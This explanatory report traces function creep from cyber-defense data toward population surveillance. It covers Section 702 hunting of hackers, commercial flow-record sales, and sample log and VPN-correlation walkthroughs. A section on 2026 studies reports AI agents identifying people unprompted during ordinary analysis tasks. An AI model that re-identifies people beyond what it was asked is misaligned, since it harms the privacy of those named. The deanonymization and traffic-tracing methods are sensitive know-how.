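# Function Creep from Cyber Defense AI Toward Population Surveillance

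## What function creep is, and why security data is prone to it

Function creep is the use of a system, dataset or legal power for purposes beyond the one that first justified it. A city might install cameras to charge drivers for entering the centre, and a few years later its police might search the footage for a stolen car, then for a witness, then for everyone who parked near a demonstration. Cybersecurity data is especially prone to function creep. Network defenders record in detail what ordinary users do online, because attackers hide among those users, and AI models can now read these records far faster than human analysts. A model that can find an intruder in the records can also use the same abilities to find a particular person, or everyone of a particular kind.

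### Creep and openly decided reuse

*Security and Function Creep* (Schneier, 2010) traces function creep in the US driver's license through three uses. The license began as proof that the holder could drive. Bars and liquor stores then accepted it as proof of age, which gave teenagers a reason to forge it, and over the decades licenses acquired photographs and tamper-resistant features. The Real ID Act added a third use, showing that the holder is not on a terrorist watch list. Schneier, a security technologist, does not object to conscious changes like these. He sees a problem when new uses accumulate in the background and nobody checks whether the original design still fits.

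*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, had noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. A system's proper activity is the job it is supposed to do. The change is transformative when the new job differs in kind from the old one, and imperceptible when it looks like one more small step. It is contestable because people would have had grounds to argue about it had they noticed.

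The last two conditions separate creep from ordinary reuse. In the longer abstract in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops explains that critics call such changes creep rather than innovation because the people responsible have not acknowledged that the change is big enough to need discussion. If a parliament debates whether a student loans office may read tax records and then votes for it, it has changed the purpose of those records openly, and even people who think the vote was wrong had a chance to object.

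An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objects that definitions like Koops's treat creep as an exception. It argues that algorithmic systems take on new functions by design, so their builders should expect repurposing, including uses that infringe rights. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the essay suggests, since Koops describes what makes a change objectionable and the essay describes how often to expect one. If the essay is right about frequency, limits added only after misuse appears will usually come too late.

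### Three routes

Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) draws on a study of Swedish surveillance law since 1945 to distinguish three ways surveillance powers expand. Lawmakers may extend a power to a new purpose or a wider group of people. Technology may make an old power do more than lawmakers foresaw, which he calls an altered affordance (an affordance is whatever a tool makes possible). Or lawmakers may keep the purpose and remove the safeguards.

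The purpose of Sweden's preventive wiretapping law changed over time. A 1973 act let the authorities tap the phones of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as members of terrorist organisations but could not safely send home. Wiretapping required a court order and usually covered no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the act and declared further exceptions "out of the question". But in 2007 the government extended preventive surveillance to people whom the Security Service expected to commit terrorism or certain other national security crimes, citing the 1973 act as evidence that the step was not new.

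All of this happened through public legislation, so it is an awkward case for any simple test of openness. Koops's question about acknowledgment is more useful here, because lawmakers voted on the understanding that little was changing.

Phone metadata, the record of who called whom and when, shows how technology can expand a legal power whose wording stays the same. In the 1960s metadata was a list of numbers dialled from a landline, but today it can include a phone's location from minute to minute. Naarttijärvi found that for decades Swedish legislators described metadata, in almost the same words, as much less sensitive than the content of calls. They stopped only when the EU's Court of Justice treated the two as almost equally sensitive.

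The removal of safeguards is the hardest of the three to see from outside. In 2008 the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, gained the power to collect communications from fibre-optic cables crossing the border. After a fierce public backlash, the government barred the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. In 2013 both gained the right to direct it, on condition that they received nothing bearing on an open criminal investigation. In 2019 that condition was dropped, because it would have forced the FRA to stop reporting on a terrorist plot once the suspicion became strong enough for police to open a case. A replacement rule keeps the police from using the intelligence in criminal investigations. Each step is defensible on its own, and the details are technical enough that few people outside the field follow them.

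### Limits on collection and limits on use

European data protection law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes through a rule called purpose limitation. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, requires an organisation to collect personal data for stated, legitimate purposes. The data may not then be "further processed in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". The rule is looser for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest.

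The rule depends on whether a new purpose is "incompatible" with the original one. To decide, regulators weigh how closely the two purposes are related, what the people concerned would expect, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards the holder has in place. The UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now has a separate article, 8A, on comparing an "original purpose" with a "new purpose". The rule constrains companies much more than intelligence agencies, because the GDPR does not cover national security and a member state can pass a law that permits a use the regulation would otherwise forbid. Some constitutional courts set their own limits on changes of purpose.

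Purpose limitation restricts both what data is collected and how it is used afterwards, and the difference matters a great deal for security data. Under a collection limit, a network operator might decline to store message contents, or might delete its logs after a week. Under a use limit, the same operator might keep a year of logs but allow searches only for malware. Many of the rules on data gathered under Section 702, the US law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, are use limits. A collection limit still protects people when a new government or owner takes over, because nobody can search records that do not exist. A use limit protects them only while the holder obeys it or is compelled to.

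After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA), a committee of the US National Academies considered whether intelligence agencies could rely on collection limits. *Science panel* (2015) reports the committee's conclusion that no software can fully replace bulk collection with targeted collection. An analyst who learns of a new suspect can study that person's past only if someone has already stored records of it. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), therefore devotes a chapter to controlling use. The committee recommended automatic controls, together with audits that agencies could share with the public.

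Network defenders keep old logs because an organisation often discovers a break-in weeks or months after it happened, and then needs the logs to work out how the attacker got in and what they took. Deleting everything after a week would protect users' privacy, but it would also erase evidence of the attack. Security data therefore tends to accumulate, with limits on how it can be used rather than how long it is kept. Limits on use are the most exposed to a change of purpose or a rollback of safeguards.

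### When the label spreads

Legal scholar Mailyn Fidler argues that the word "cybersecurity" is itself subject to creep, as policymakers recast more and more problems as matters of cybersecurity. Fidler, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls this "cybersecuritization" in a University of Illinois Law Review article, which the center introduces in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep* (2026). The article's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026), lists misinformation, children's use of social media, antitrust rules, alleged misconduct by journalists and laws against sex trafficking as examples.

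Fidler argues that the label changes how officials decide. Once relabeled, these problems look like urgent threats rather than important matters open to argument. That urgency qualifies them for exceptional legal treatment and lets them override competing concerns. Officials also begin to defer to security specialists and the remedies they propose. The public has more difficulty seeing the reasons for the final decision, and trust declines.

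The argument has older roots in international relations, where Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, applied securitization theory to computer networks. The theory examines how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter and what political actors may then do in the name of security. Hansen and Nissenbaum observed that the security of a network or an individual gains political weight when it is connected to something larger, such as the state, society, the nation or the economy.

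Fidler's cases concern policy labels and are not evidence that anyone has misused a particular security log, but they do suggest how misuse could go unnoticed. Suppose a rule allows a company to share network logs "for cybersecurity purposes". If officials come to treat foreign propaganda or the organising of a protest as a cybersecurity problem, the rule covers those too without being amended. Widening the label is not always an abuse, because some problems do acquire a real computer security side over time. The test is whether the remedy deals with an attack on a computer system or with what people say and do.

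### What defenders collect

Security teams work mainly with four kinds of record.

- Flow records, often called NetFlow after a widely used format, log which internet address contacted which other address, when and with how much traffic. They leave out the content. Some companies sell them.
- Domain lookups are the requests a device sends to turn a site's name into a numeric address. A log of them reads much like a list of the sites and apps a person has used.
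- Packet contents are the data itself. Deep packet inspection examines them as they pass, often for cyber signatures, which are patterns such as a known string of malicious code. Encryption now hides most contents from outsiders, although an employer can decrypt traffic at its own gateway.
- Device logs come from the computers themselves. They record logins, the programs that ran, the files that users opened and sometimes the commands they typed.

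Encryption protects less than users may think. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) examined what an internet provider, a VPN company or a corporate gateway can learn without reading any content. It found that a simulated observer given only the lengths, directions and timing of packets, in runs of 1,000, could infer how a person browses as well as which site they visit. The traffic came from AI agents driving a real browser, because labeled traffic from human volunteers is hard to gather, so how well the method would work on real people remains open.

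A signature search can be fairly narrow. The equipment compares each packet with a list of known patterns and can let everything else go without storing it. This method fails when an attacker uses a new tool or a stolen password, because there is no known pattern to match. Defenders then look for anomalies, which they can recognize only if they know what is usual on the network. A login at three in the morning may be normal for a night nurse but unusual for an accountant. To tell the difference, the system has to keep records of both of them and of everyone else, including people who have done nothing wrong.

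### One log, two questions

The following lines are invented. They show a university's flow records joined to its domain lookups, so each line gives the time, the device, the site and the amount of data sent in each direction.

| Time | Device | Site contacted | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 02:00:04 | laptop-114 | cdn-sync.example | 412 B | 180 B |
| Mon 02:10:04 | laptop-114 | cdn-sync.example | 412 B | 180 B |
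| Mon 02:20:05 | laptop-114 | cdn-sync.example | 412 B | 180 B |
| Mon 02:30:04 | laptop-114 | cdn-sync.example | 412 B | 180 B |
| Mon 23:41:17 | laptop-207 | crisis-line.example | 38 kB | 95 kB |
| Tue 08:12:50 | laptop-207 | campus-clinic.example | 9 kB | 120 kB |
| Tue 12:30:22 | laptop-114 | saturday-march.example | 6 kB | 210 kB |
| Tue 12:34:41 | laptop-322 | saturday-march.example | 5 kB | 208 kB |

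To find infected machines, an analyst groups the log lines by device and site and calculates the time between connections. Laptop-114 contacts cdn-sync.example at gaps of 600, 601 and 599 seconds, in the middle of the night, with the same small amounts of data each time. People do not browse that regularly, but malware waiting for instructions connects this way, as do many harmless programs that check for updates. The analyst therefore counts how many other devices on campus contact the same site. If thousands do, the program is probably an updater. If laptop-114 is the only one, the laptop needs attention. The analyst can make this comparison only because the log covers everyone.

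An investigator wants to know who contacted the crisis hotline or the protest site. Without doing any arithmetic, the investigator filters the log for those two sites, finds laptops 207, 114 and 322, and looks up their owners in the university's login records. Searching the log for laptop-207 also shows a visit to the clinic's site the next morning.

The investigator needed no new equipment or data, only permission or a lack of anyone to refuse it. The investigator may also be wrong about the people, since laptop-207 may belong to a volunteer who staffs the hotline or to a student who lent it to a friend. Even the defender, acting in good faith, has read something private, because tracing how laptop-114 became infected means pulling all its log lines, including the one about the march.

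The university could replace device names with codes and keep the key locked away until an analyst confirms an infection. The defender's calculations would give the same results. Hiding the site names would be harder, because nobody knows in advance which site an attacker will use. The codes protect people only if nobody can identify them from the behavior in the log.

### What language models add

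That last condition used to hold reasonably well, because working back from behavior to a name took skilled labor. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how AI has changed this. Older analysis platforms joined datasets through a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number, and needed analysts to sort the information into categories first. Large language models can process reports, transcripts and posts without that sorting, connect records that share no identifier through what a person wrote and how, and answer open questions. The investigator in the university example had to know which two sites to look for. With a model, the same investigator could ask who on campus seems likely to join a protest and have the model select the relevant traces.

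Of the three routes, this is a change of technology. A rule written when such a search took a team of analysts several weeks may still be in force, unchanged, when one person can run it in an afternoon.

A language model can give wrong answers with confidence. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. It adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one. In the protest example, the error harms a student who never knew about the question.

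### How well models re-identify people

Three studies from 2026 measure the linking ability directly, though none used network security logs. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) came closest, using search histories that AOL released in 2006 with code numbers in place of names. A list of one person's searches is similar to a list of their domain lookups, though searches contain more words. The team removed histories in which users had searched for themselves, then picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or niche interests. Given only a history and web access, an AI agent produced 10 names that the researchers could confirm by hand against public evidence. This one-in-four rate doesn't apply to the public at large, because the team chose histories with plenty of clues.

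The same paper reports a controlled test on Netflix film ratings. The agent received part of one user's history, with some ratings shifted by a star and dates moved by up to three weeks, and had to find the matching record among 1,000 anonymous users. With eight films, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 99.0% of the targets and an older hand-built algorithm found at least 98.3%, so the model added almost nothing. With only two films, GPT-5 found 79.2%, the algorithm between 56.0% and 60.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53.3%, so only GPT-5 beat the algorithm. Both models are now more than a year old.

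Another experiment matters more for security work, because nobody asked the agent to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small tables with exactly one person in common and gave the agent an ordinary analytical task that needed both. Some pairs contained times and places, such as when people start work and when they enter restricted zones, which real security logs also record. Averaged across all the kinds of data, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to respect privacy cut those figures to 7% and zero, but the agents did somewhat worse on the task. When the user named a target, the same instruction lowered Claude's score on the legitimate work from 0.99 to 0.45. This evidence suggests that an analyst who asks an agent to explain an odd pattern across two logs could receive a name without asking for one.

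*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost of identifying people from their online accounts. The researchers collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, and removed everything that identified them directly. An agent with web search named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for nearly all the rest, at $1 to $4 a profile. In a larger test, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. When tuned so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system found 45.1% of the matches, against 0.1% for a method adapted from the original Netflix attack. The researchers acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are easier to find than people who are hiding. The system would probably find a smaller share of people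 who are hiding.

Removing names does little to stop this. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew whom each one described. The five best model setups identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The researchers then used software to mask names and places in 143 interviews that at least one setup had solved, and at least one of twelve setups still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Instructing the models not to identify anyone cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, the largest drop of any measure tested. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it during its search.

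These high figures come from a favorable population, people who had introduced themselves to strangers on Reddit. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate may be of little use to an agency with a few suspects, but it would yield many names for one that holds records on millions of people. Such an agency would also have login records and subscriber data that the researchers lacked.

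Safeguards inside the models face two difficulties. First, Lermen and colleagues point out that their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless to a provider watching for misuse. Second, two of the five best setups in the interview study ran on open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone with enough hardware can run without a provider watching.

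## How the NSA came to hunt hackers under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies compel American companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 to follow terrorists and other foreign intelligence targets, whom the agencies tracked mainly by email address and phone number. In 2012, the Justice Department allowed the NSA to use the same law to search internet cables for malicious code. Congress had not voted on that use, and the public learned the details only in 2015, from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

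### Whom the agencies may target

The law grew out of a secret surveillance program that President George W. Bush ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001, without court approval. The press disclosed the program in 2005, and Congress then gave it a legal basis, first in a temporary 2007 act and then in Section 702. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is a recent official account by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, written ahead of the latest renewal deadline. The board lacked a quorum and did not vote on the report, so it reflects only the staff's judgment.

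An agency may target only a "non-US person" whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States. That excludes US citizens, permanent residents and American companies, wherever they are. The agency also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States. The target can be an individual, a group or an organisation, and the analyst must expect it to send, receive or hold foreign intelligence of an approved kind. The analyst then enters a selector, usually an email address or phone number the target uses. The agencies had about 349,823 targets in 2025.

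Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the FISA Court, each covering a category of intelligence such as terrorism or foreign governments. They also submit rules for choosing targets and for keeping, sharing and searching what the agencies collect. The court can approve the package for up to a year or send it back for changes, but it does not approve individual targets.

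Once it has approval, the government collects communications in two ways. Email and cloud companies hand over the communications of selected accounts, under an arrangement known from the leaked documents as PRISM. Telecommunications companies give the NSA access to the cables that carry international traffic, which the agency calls upstream collection. Equipment there has to check passing traffic against the list of selectors to find matches.

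The agencies also collect Americans' messages with foreign targets. If a target in Karachi writes to a cousin in Ohio, they collect the cousin's replies too. Three federal appeals courts have held that this "incidental" collection needs no warrant. Agencies may later search the stored messages for an American's name, which is the most disputed part of the program. The oversight board concluded in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for repressing dissent, partly because it cannot be used to monitor any American comprehensively. That conclusion is most reassuring when the selector is a foreigner's email address.

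### From email addresses to malicious code

*Hunting for Hackers, N.S.A. Secretly Expands Internet Spying at U.S. Border* (Savage, Angwin and colleagues, 2015), published by The New York Times and ProPublica, uses Snowden's documents to trace how the NSA came to hunt hackers under Section 702. In May 2009 the new Obama administration was rethinking its cybersecurity policy. According to a classified annex, relying on "theoretical distinctions between armed attacks, terrorism and criminal activity" might prove impractical. Around then the NSA, which also defends military and intelligence networks, proposed using Section 702 for cybersecurity.

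Email addresses were of limited use for finding hackers. Traffic from a break-in may show only which machine it is going to and what code it contains, so the NSA wanted to use internet addresses and cyber signatures as selectors. Both identify people less well than an email address does. An internet address may lead to an innocent company's server that hackers have taken over. A signature isn't tied to any particular person, and the collection equipment will match it in anyone's traffic.

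Upstream collection already caught messages to a selector, messages from it, and messages that merely mentioned it (which the agencies called "abouts" collection). Jonathan Mayer, then a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford Law School, argued in *The NSA's Domestic Cybersecurity Surveillance* (Web Policy, 2015) that a threat signature fits none of these descriptions and so amounted to a fourth kind of interception.

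By March 2012 the NSA had drafted a separate certification for cyber threats. In a newsletter item leaked and published as NSA (2015), agency staff wrote that the existing certifications already allowed signatures as selectors. They added that the NSA and its overseers in the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office had yet to reach "a common understanding" of how this would work.

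In two secret memos that year, the Justice Department approved the use of cyber signatures in May and internet addresses in July. Its lawyers relied on the court's existing approval for intelligence on foreign governments instead of seeking a new category, so the NSA needed some evidence that the hackers worked for a specific foreign power. The court knew something about the matter, since the newsletter mentions its guidance on signatures, but Savage and colleagues do not report what that guidance was.

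The NSA soon complained that the condition left a "huge collection gap". Different intruders can use the same malware, and careful ones hide their location or imitate someone else, so analysts often cannot tell at first whether they are watching a government or a gang. The agency wanted the separate certification so that it could follow any "malicious cyberactivity" before knowing who was behind it. The newsletter called this one of the highest priorities of the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander.

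A former senior intelligence official told the reporters that the government never asked the court for that authority. One possible reason is that the court had recently ruled against the NSA over the same cables. According to emptywheel's *The Timing of the Contemplated Upstream Cyber-Grab*, the draft followed a six-month dispute in which Judge John Bates found part of upstream collection unconstitutional. The official did not give this reason, which is an inference from the dates.

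Later evidence fits the official's account. The court has approved four certifications, covering foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking, but none specifically for cyber threats. PCLOB's staff also write, however, that cybersecurity targets may fall under any of the four, and they describe the program's use against hackers who do not work for a state. This is broader than the 2012 rule, because a terrorist group's hackers could now qualify without a link to a government. A criminal gang unconnected to the four categories should still not qualify.

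### Copying what the hackers steal

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a hospital in Ohio and sends the patient files to a server abroad. The NSA has already entered the server's address as a selector, so collection equipment detects the address and copies the traffic as the files cross the border. The NSA now holds the patient files too, and the more of the theft it monitors, the more of the files it collects.

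Collecting data that hackers have stolen differs from ordinary incidental collection, in which an American has chosen to write to a foreign target and the agencies hold only what the two exchanged. When hackers steal a hospital's records, the patients have never contacted the target, and how much of their information is collected depends on what the hackers took. If the hackers copy a company's mail server, the stolen data may include years of messages between Americans that no analyst could lawfully have selected. Savage and colleagues quote an internal NSA document acknowledging that hacker signatures "pull in a lot".

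An NSA lawyer saw the difficulty before the Justice Department wrote its memos. According to a 2010 training document, the lawyer suggested keeping stolen data out of the agency's regular repository so that analysts working on unrelated subjects could not search it. This use limit would have relied on separate storage, and cyber analysts could still have studied the theft. Savage and colleagues could not establish whether the NSA or the FBI had adopted it or any other extra limit on victims' data.

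The FBI had a separate route to similar data. In 2011 it obtained a new kind of wiretap order from the FISA Court to collect traffic to and from internet addresses linked to certain governments. In 2012 it negotiated the use of the NSA's equipment on the international cables to carry out those orders. The bureau planned to keep what the NSA intercepted for it in a "cyberdata repository" at Quantico, Virginia.

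A separate repository protects people only if the rules on searching it are also separate. The FBI investigates crimes as well as spies, and prosecutors can use information about Americans that is picked up incidentally in surveillance of foreigners. An archive stolen by hackers might contain evidence of tax fraud by the company it was taken from. When asked about this in 2015, the FBI pointed to its existing procedures for victims' data and said it continually reviewed its policies, but it did not describe a rule that would keep investigators from using such evidence against the victim.

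### Foreign intelligence or police work

The government argued in its defense that foreign hackers are an obvious intelligence target. Brian Hale, the spokesman for the director of national intelligence, told the reporters that targeting people overseas who carry out hostile cyber activity for a foreign power is "a lawful foreign intelligence purpose". FISA gives this some support, because its definition of foreign intelligence includes information about sabotage, attacks and clandestine intelligence activities by foreign powers. That definition covers a foreign intelligence service stealing secrets from an American defense contractor, whether it uses a spy or software.

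Mayer told Savage and colleagues that the NSA's activities ran "smack into law enforcement land", and that a major decision about how to organise American cybersecurity had been made without public discussion. Most hacking is a crime that the police would investigate with warrants. Intelligence agencies work to a lower legal standard, and a "wall" once restricted what they could share with criminal investigators. The government removed these restrictions after September 11 to help terrorism investigations.

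The secrecy also affected Congress, which renewed Section 702 without changes in December 2012. In emptywheel's *In Advance of FISA Amendments Act Reauthorization, DOJ Did Not Tell Congress* (2015), the surveillance journalist Marcy Wheeler examined a white paper that the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees that May for members to read before the vote. The paper's passage on upstream collection has one redaction, which concerns terrorists, and the rest describes only email addresses and phone numbers, so Wheeler infers that the paper did not mention signatures. She acknowledges that the department may have told Congress some other way, but she found no public record of it.

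Some signs of this use were public before 2015. emptywheel's *Section 702 Used for Cybersecurity* lists examples from June 2013 onward, including a draft surveillance reform bill that would have given the NSA six months to stop upstream targeting for cyber purposes. People who followed the subject closely could work out that the NSA was using the program against hackers, but they could not see or debate the Justice Department's conditions.

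Under Koops's definition, the approved use is a borderline case of function creep. Spying on foreign governments was part of the program's proper activity from the start, so hunting their hackers looks like a modest step. Changing the selector was a larger one, because the NSA went from searching for a known person's messages to searching everyone's traffic for a pattern, and the government made the change through a legal interpretation that nobody outside could contest. The certification the NSA wanted would have been a clearer change of purpose, because it would have covered criminals with no foreign sponsor. Needing the court's permission seems to have limited the NSA there, although the only evidence is one anonymous official and the absence of a cyber category since.

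In 2017, the NSA stopped "abouts" collection, the part of upstream collection that gathered messages referring to a target but neither to nor from one. Congress banned the practice in 2024. It is unclear whether the ban also covers traffic that only matches a signature, and PCLOB's staff do not discuss signatures in their account of the ban.

According to the staff, the NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time between June 2021 and November 2024. That figure compares the number of errors with the number of selectors in use. It is good evidence that analysts follow the rules, but it doesn't measure whether the rules allow too much.

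### New purposes since 2024

The 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act tightened the rules on FBI searches but expanded the program by adding the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that drive overdose deaths to the definition of foreign intelligence. In December 2024 the government asked the FISA Court to approve a certification for this new category.

In February 2025 the court accepted the new category but rejected the rules for how the NSA and the CIA would handle the data. FISA sets a higher standard for information about Americans, which must be necessary to protect the country against a threat, not just related to it. The court thought drug cases would bring in far more information that fell short of this standard than the other categories did. For instance, an analyst might learn that an American was selling pills, which could help a prosecutor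 without being necessary to stop an international trafficking network.

The agencies wrote the standard into their rules and gave staff guidance on applying it, and the court approved the new rules in April 2025. The court also required quarterly statistics and random samples of searches, with the written justification for each. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) explained in its release of the opinions that only the NSA and the CIA may use the collected data for analysis, while the FBI may give technical help. They can still pass finished reports to the police, under stricter conditions than usual. The government told the court that these conditions would keep the certification from becoming an "instrument of ordinary crime control".

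The court could demand these changes because the government needed its approval for a new category. In 2012, the Justice Department had instead fitted cyber signatures into a category the court had already approved, and no comparable public opinion shows what conditions a judge would have set. Function creep is hardest to see when an agency successfully argues that a new use belongs to an old category, and agencies have an incentive to make that argument.

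The 2024 law also allowed a use of the stored messages far removed from the purpose of their collection. It requires at least one agency's search rules to allow the vetting of every foreigner applying to travel to the United States. Officials can check applicants against the data without suspecting them of anything. Congress decided this openly, so it is not creep in Koops's sense, but it makes the data useful to many more officials. PCLOB's staff suggest that current vetting may fall short of what Congress intended, which is an argument for more vetting.

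A third change expanded which companies must help. In 2022 the court held that one company was not a "communication service provider" as FISA defined the term, and an appeals court agreed. Congress responded by extending the definition to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions that include homes, hotels and restaurants. Critics feared this could reach almost any business with a server room. The Justice Department promised in letters to Congress to use the wider definition only for the type of company in the court case, and has told PCLOB that it is keeping the promise. The statute does not contain this limit, so a later attorney general could go further.

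### Cyber defense as an argument for renewal

Hunting hackers, a use the Justice Department approved in secret, is now one of the main public arguments for keeping Section 702. According to PCLOB's staff, the FBI used Section 702 to discover Chinese attempts to hack an American transportation hub, then warned the network's operators. In another case, the FBI learned that Iranian hackers had researched a former senior US official and alerted the official. In the second half of the 2025 fiscal year, 95% of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats relied on information from the program.

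The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published a similar case for renewal. The article argued that the FBI needs Section 702 to identify victims, warn them before an attack begins and help them close the back doors that hackers leave behind. It also conceded that the FBI's earlier searches of the data had been unacceptable.

These examples come from the agencies, which choose what to declassify, and the 95% figure measures how much the FBI depends on the program rather than how many attacks it has stopped. Still, the program plausibly helps victims, which complicates the objection to copying their data. An analyst who sees stolen files on their way to a hacker's server can often tell whose they are and warn the owner. If the NSA copied none of the data, the hospital's patients would be protected from the NSA, but the hospital might not learn of the theft. The 2010 proposal to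 store stolen data separately would have preserved most of the benefit to victims.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress had put off an April deadline. Democrats blocked short and long extensions because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Trump called their move "extortion", according to The Washington Times (2026). He also said he would not sign a renewal unless Congress tied it to a bill requiring voters to prove their citizenship, Fox News' *SEE IT* (2026) reported. Pulte served only briefly, and Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, now holds the post.

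Collection continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders in force at the time remain valid until they expire. The FISA Court had approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still comply with existing directives, and the law protects them from lawsuits for doing so.

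If Congress does nothing by then, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the address or account in question. For cyber defense, this would bring back the problem the NSA complained about in 2012, under a stricter standard, because analysts would have to identify a hacker's sponsor to a judge's satisfaction before collecting. A judge can approve surveillance of hackers' internet addresses, as the FBI's 2011 orders show, but those orders covered addresses already linked to governments.

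On June 6 the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to make up for the lost authority. The FISA Court might not review surveillance under such an order each year, which would remove the check that led to the changes to the drug rules.

Supporters have tried to renew the law before the new Congress takes office in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking for renewal. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Republican senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence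 Committee, also wanted a vote before January, and warned that "a very different 702" would emerge from the next Congress.

More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan in a November 12 letter, asking for a full debate and a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought such a requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

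Members would be voting without the court's March 2026 opinion. The opinion found serious problems with the tools agencies use to filter searches, and the government missed a September 13 deadline for publishing it, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The opinion was still unpublished when the community news site anoni.net reviewed the dispute on December 4, in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Negotiators from the two chambers had not yet settled whether the defense bill would include Section 702, or whether a renewal would require warrants.

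## Internet traffic records collected for defense and sold to government

Section 702 requires a court to review the program every year and bars the agencies from targeting anyone inside the United States. Neither rule applies when an agency buys internet data from a company. For years, American military and intelligence agencies have bought access to flow records that private firms gather for network defenders. The best documented seller is Team Cymru, a cybersecurity firm whose tool for searching the records was called Augury.

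### From internet providers to buyers

Internet providers' routers routinely produce flow records. Hackers pass their traffic through servers in many countries, so each provider sees only its own part of an attack. A firm that pools records from many providers can follow much more of the path. According to industry sources in *How Data Brokers Sell Access to the Backbone of the Internet*, published in 2021 by Vice's technology site, Motherboard, providers give Team Cymru their flow records in return for threat intelligence, which is information about attackers such as the addresses of servers that control malware. Team Cymru then sells access to corporate security teams, researchers and government agencies.

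A customer can enter almost any internet address and a time period and get back records of traffic to and from that address. Team Cymru told the office of Senator Ron Wyden that it limits how much of the database any one client can retrieve. It did not tell Motherboard which providers take part or whether their users had consented. One source said the users "almost certainly don't" know.

Some companies in the same market set stricter limits. Dave Schaeffer, the chief executive of Cogent Communications, told Motherboard that the carrier gives its flow records to nobody. He said Cogent handles about 22% of the world's internet traffic. Its refusal protects its users only in part, because their traffic also crosses other carriers' networks. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, advertised access to a sample of about 80% of global flows, but said it shows its business customers only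 the traffic to and from their own networks. Team Cymru's product has no such limit.

### Following traffic through a VPN

A virtual private network (VPN) passes a user's traffic through an intermediary server, so the website receives the server's address instead of the user's. Suppose the student with laptop-114, who opened the protest site in the university log, had done so from home through a VPN. The visit would consist of two connections, one from the student's home to the VPN server and one from there to the site. The VPN encrypts the contents, but flow records can still be made because they contain only addresses, times and amounts of data.

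An analyst looks up the protest site's address and finds that it sent about 210 kB to the VPN server at 12:30:22. The analyst then lists the server's other connections and looks for a home address that received slightly more than 210 kB within the same few seconds. On a busy server, several customers may match. If the student visits the site again the next day, the analyst repeats the comparison and keeps only the addresses that match both times. Hackers often use several intermediaries in a row, and the analyst can work back through them in the same way. Team Cymru promised in a brochure to trace malicious activity through "a dozen or more proxies and VPNs".

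As with the university log, a defender tracing an attack on a hospital and an investigator starting from the protest site use the same method. It yields an IP address, and the agency still has to learn who was using it, usually by subpoenaing the internet provider.

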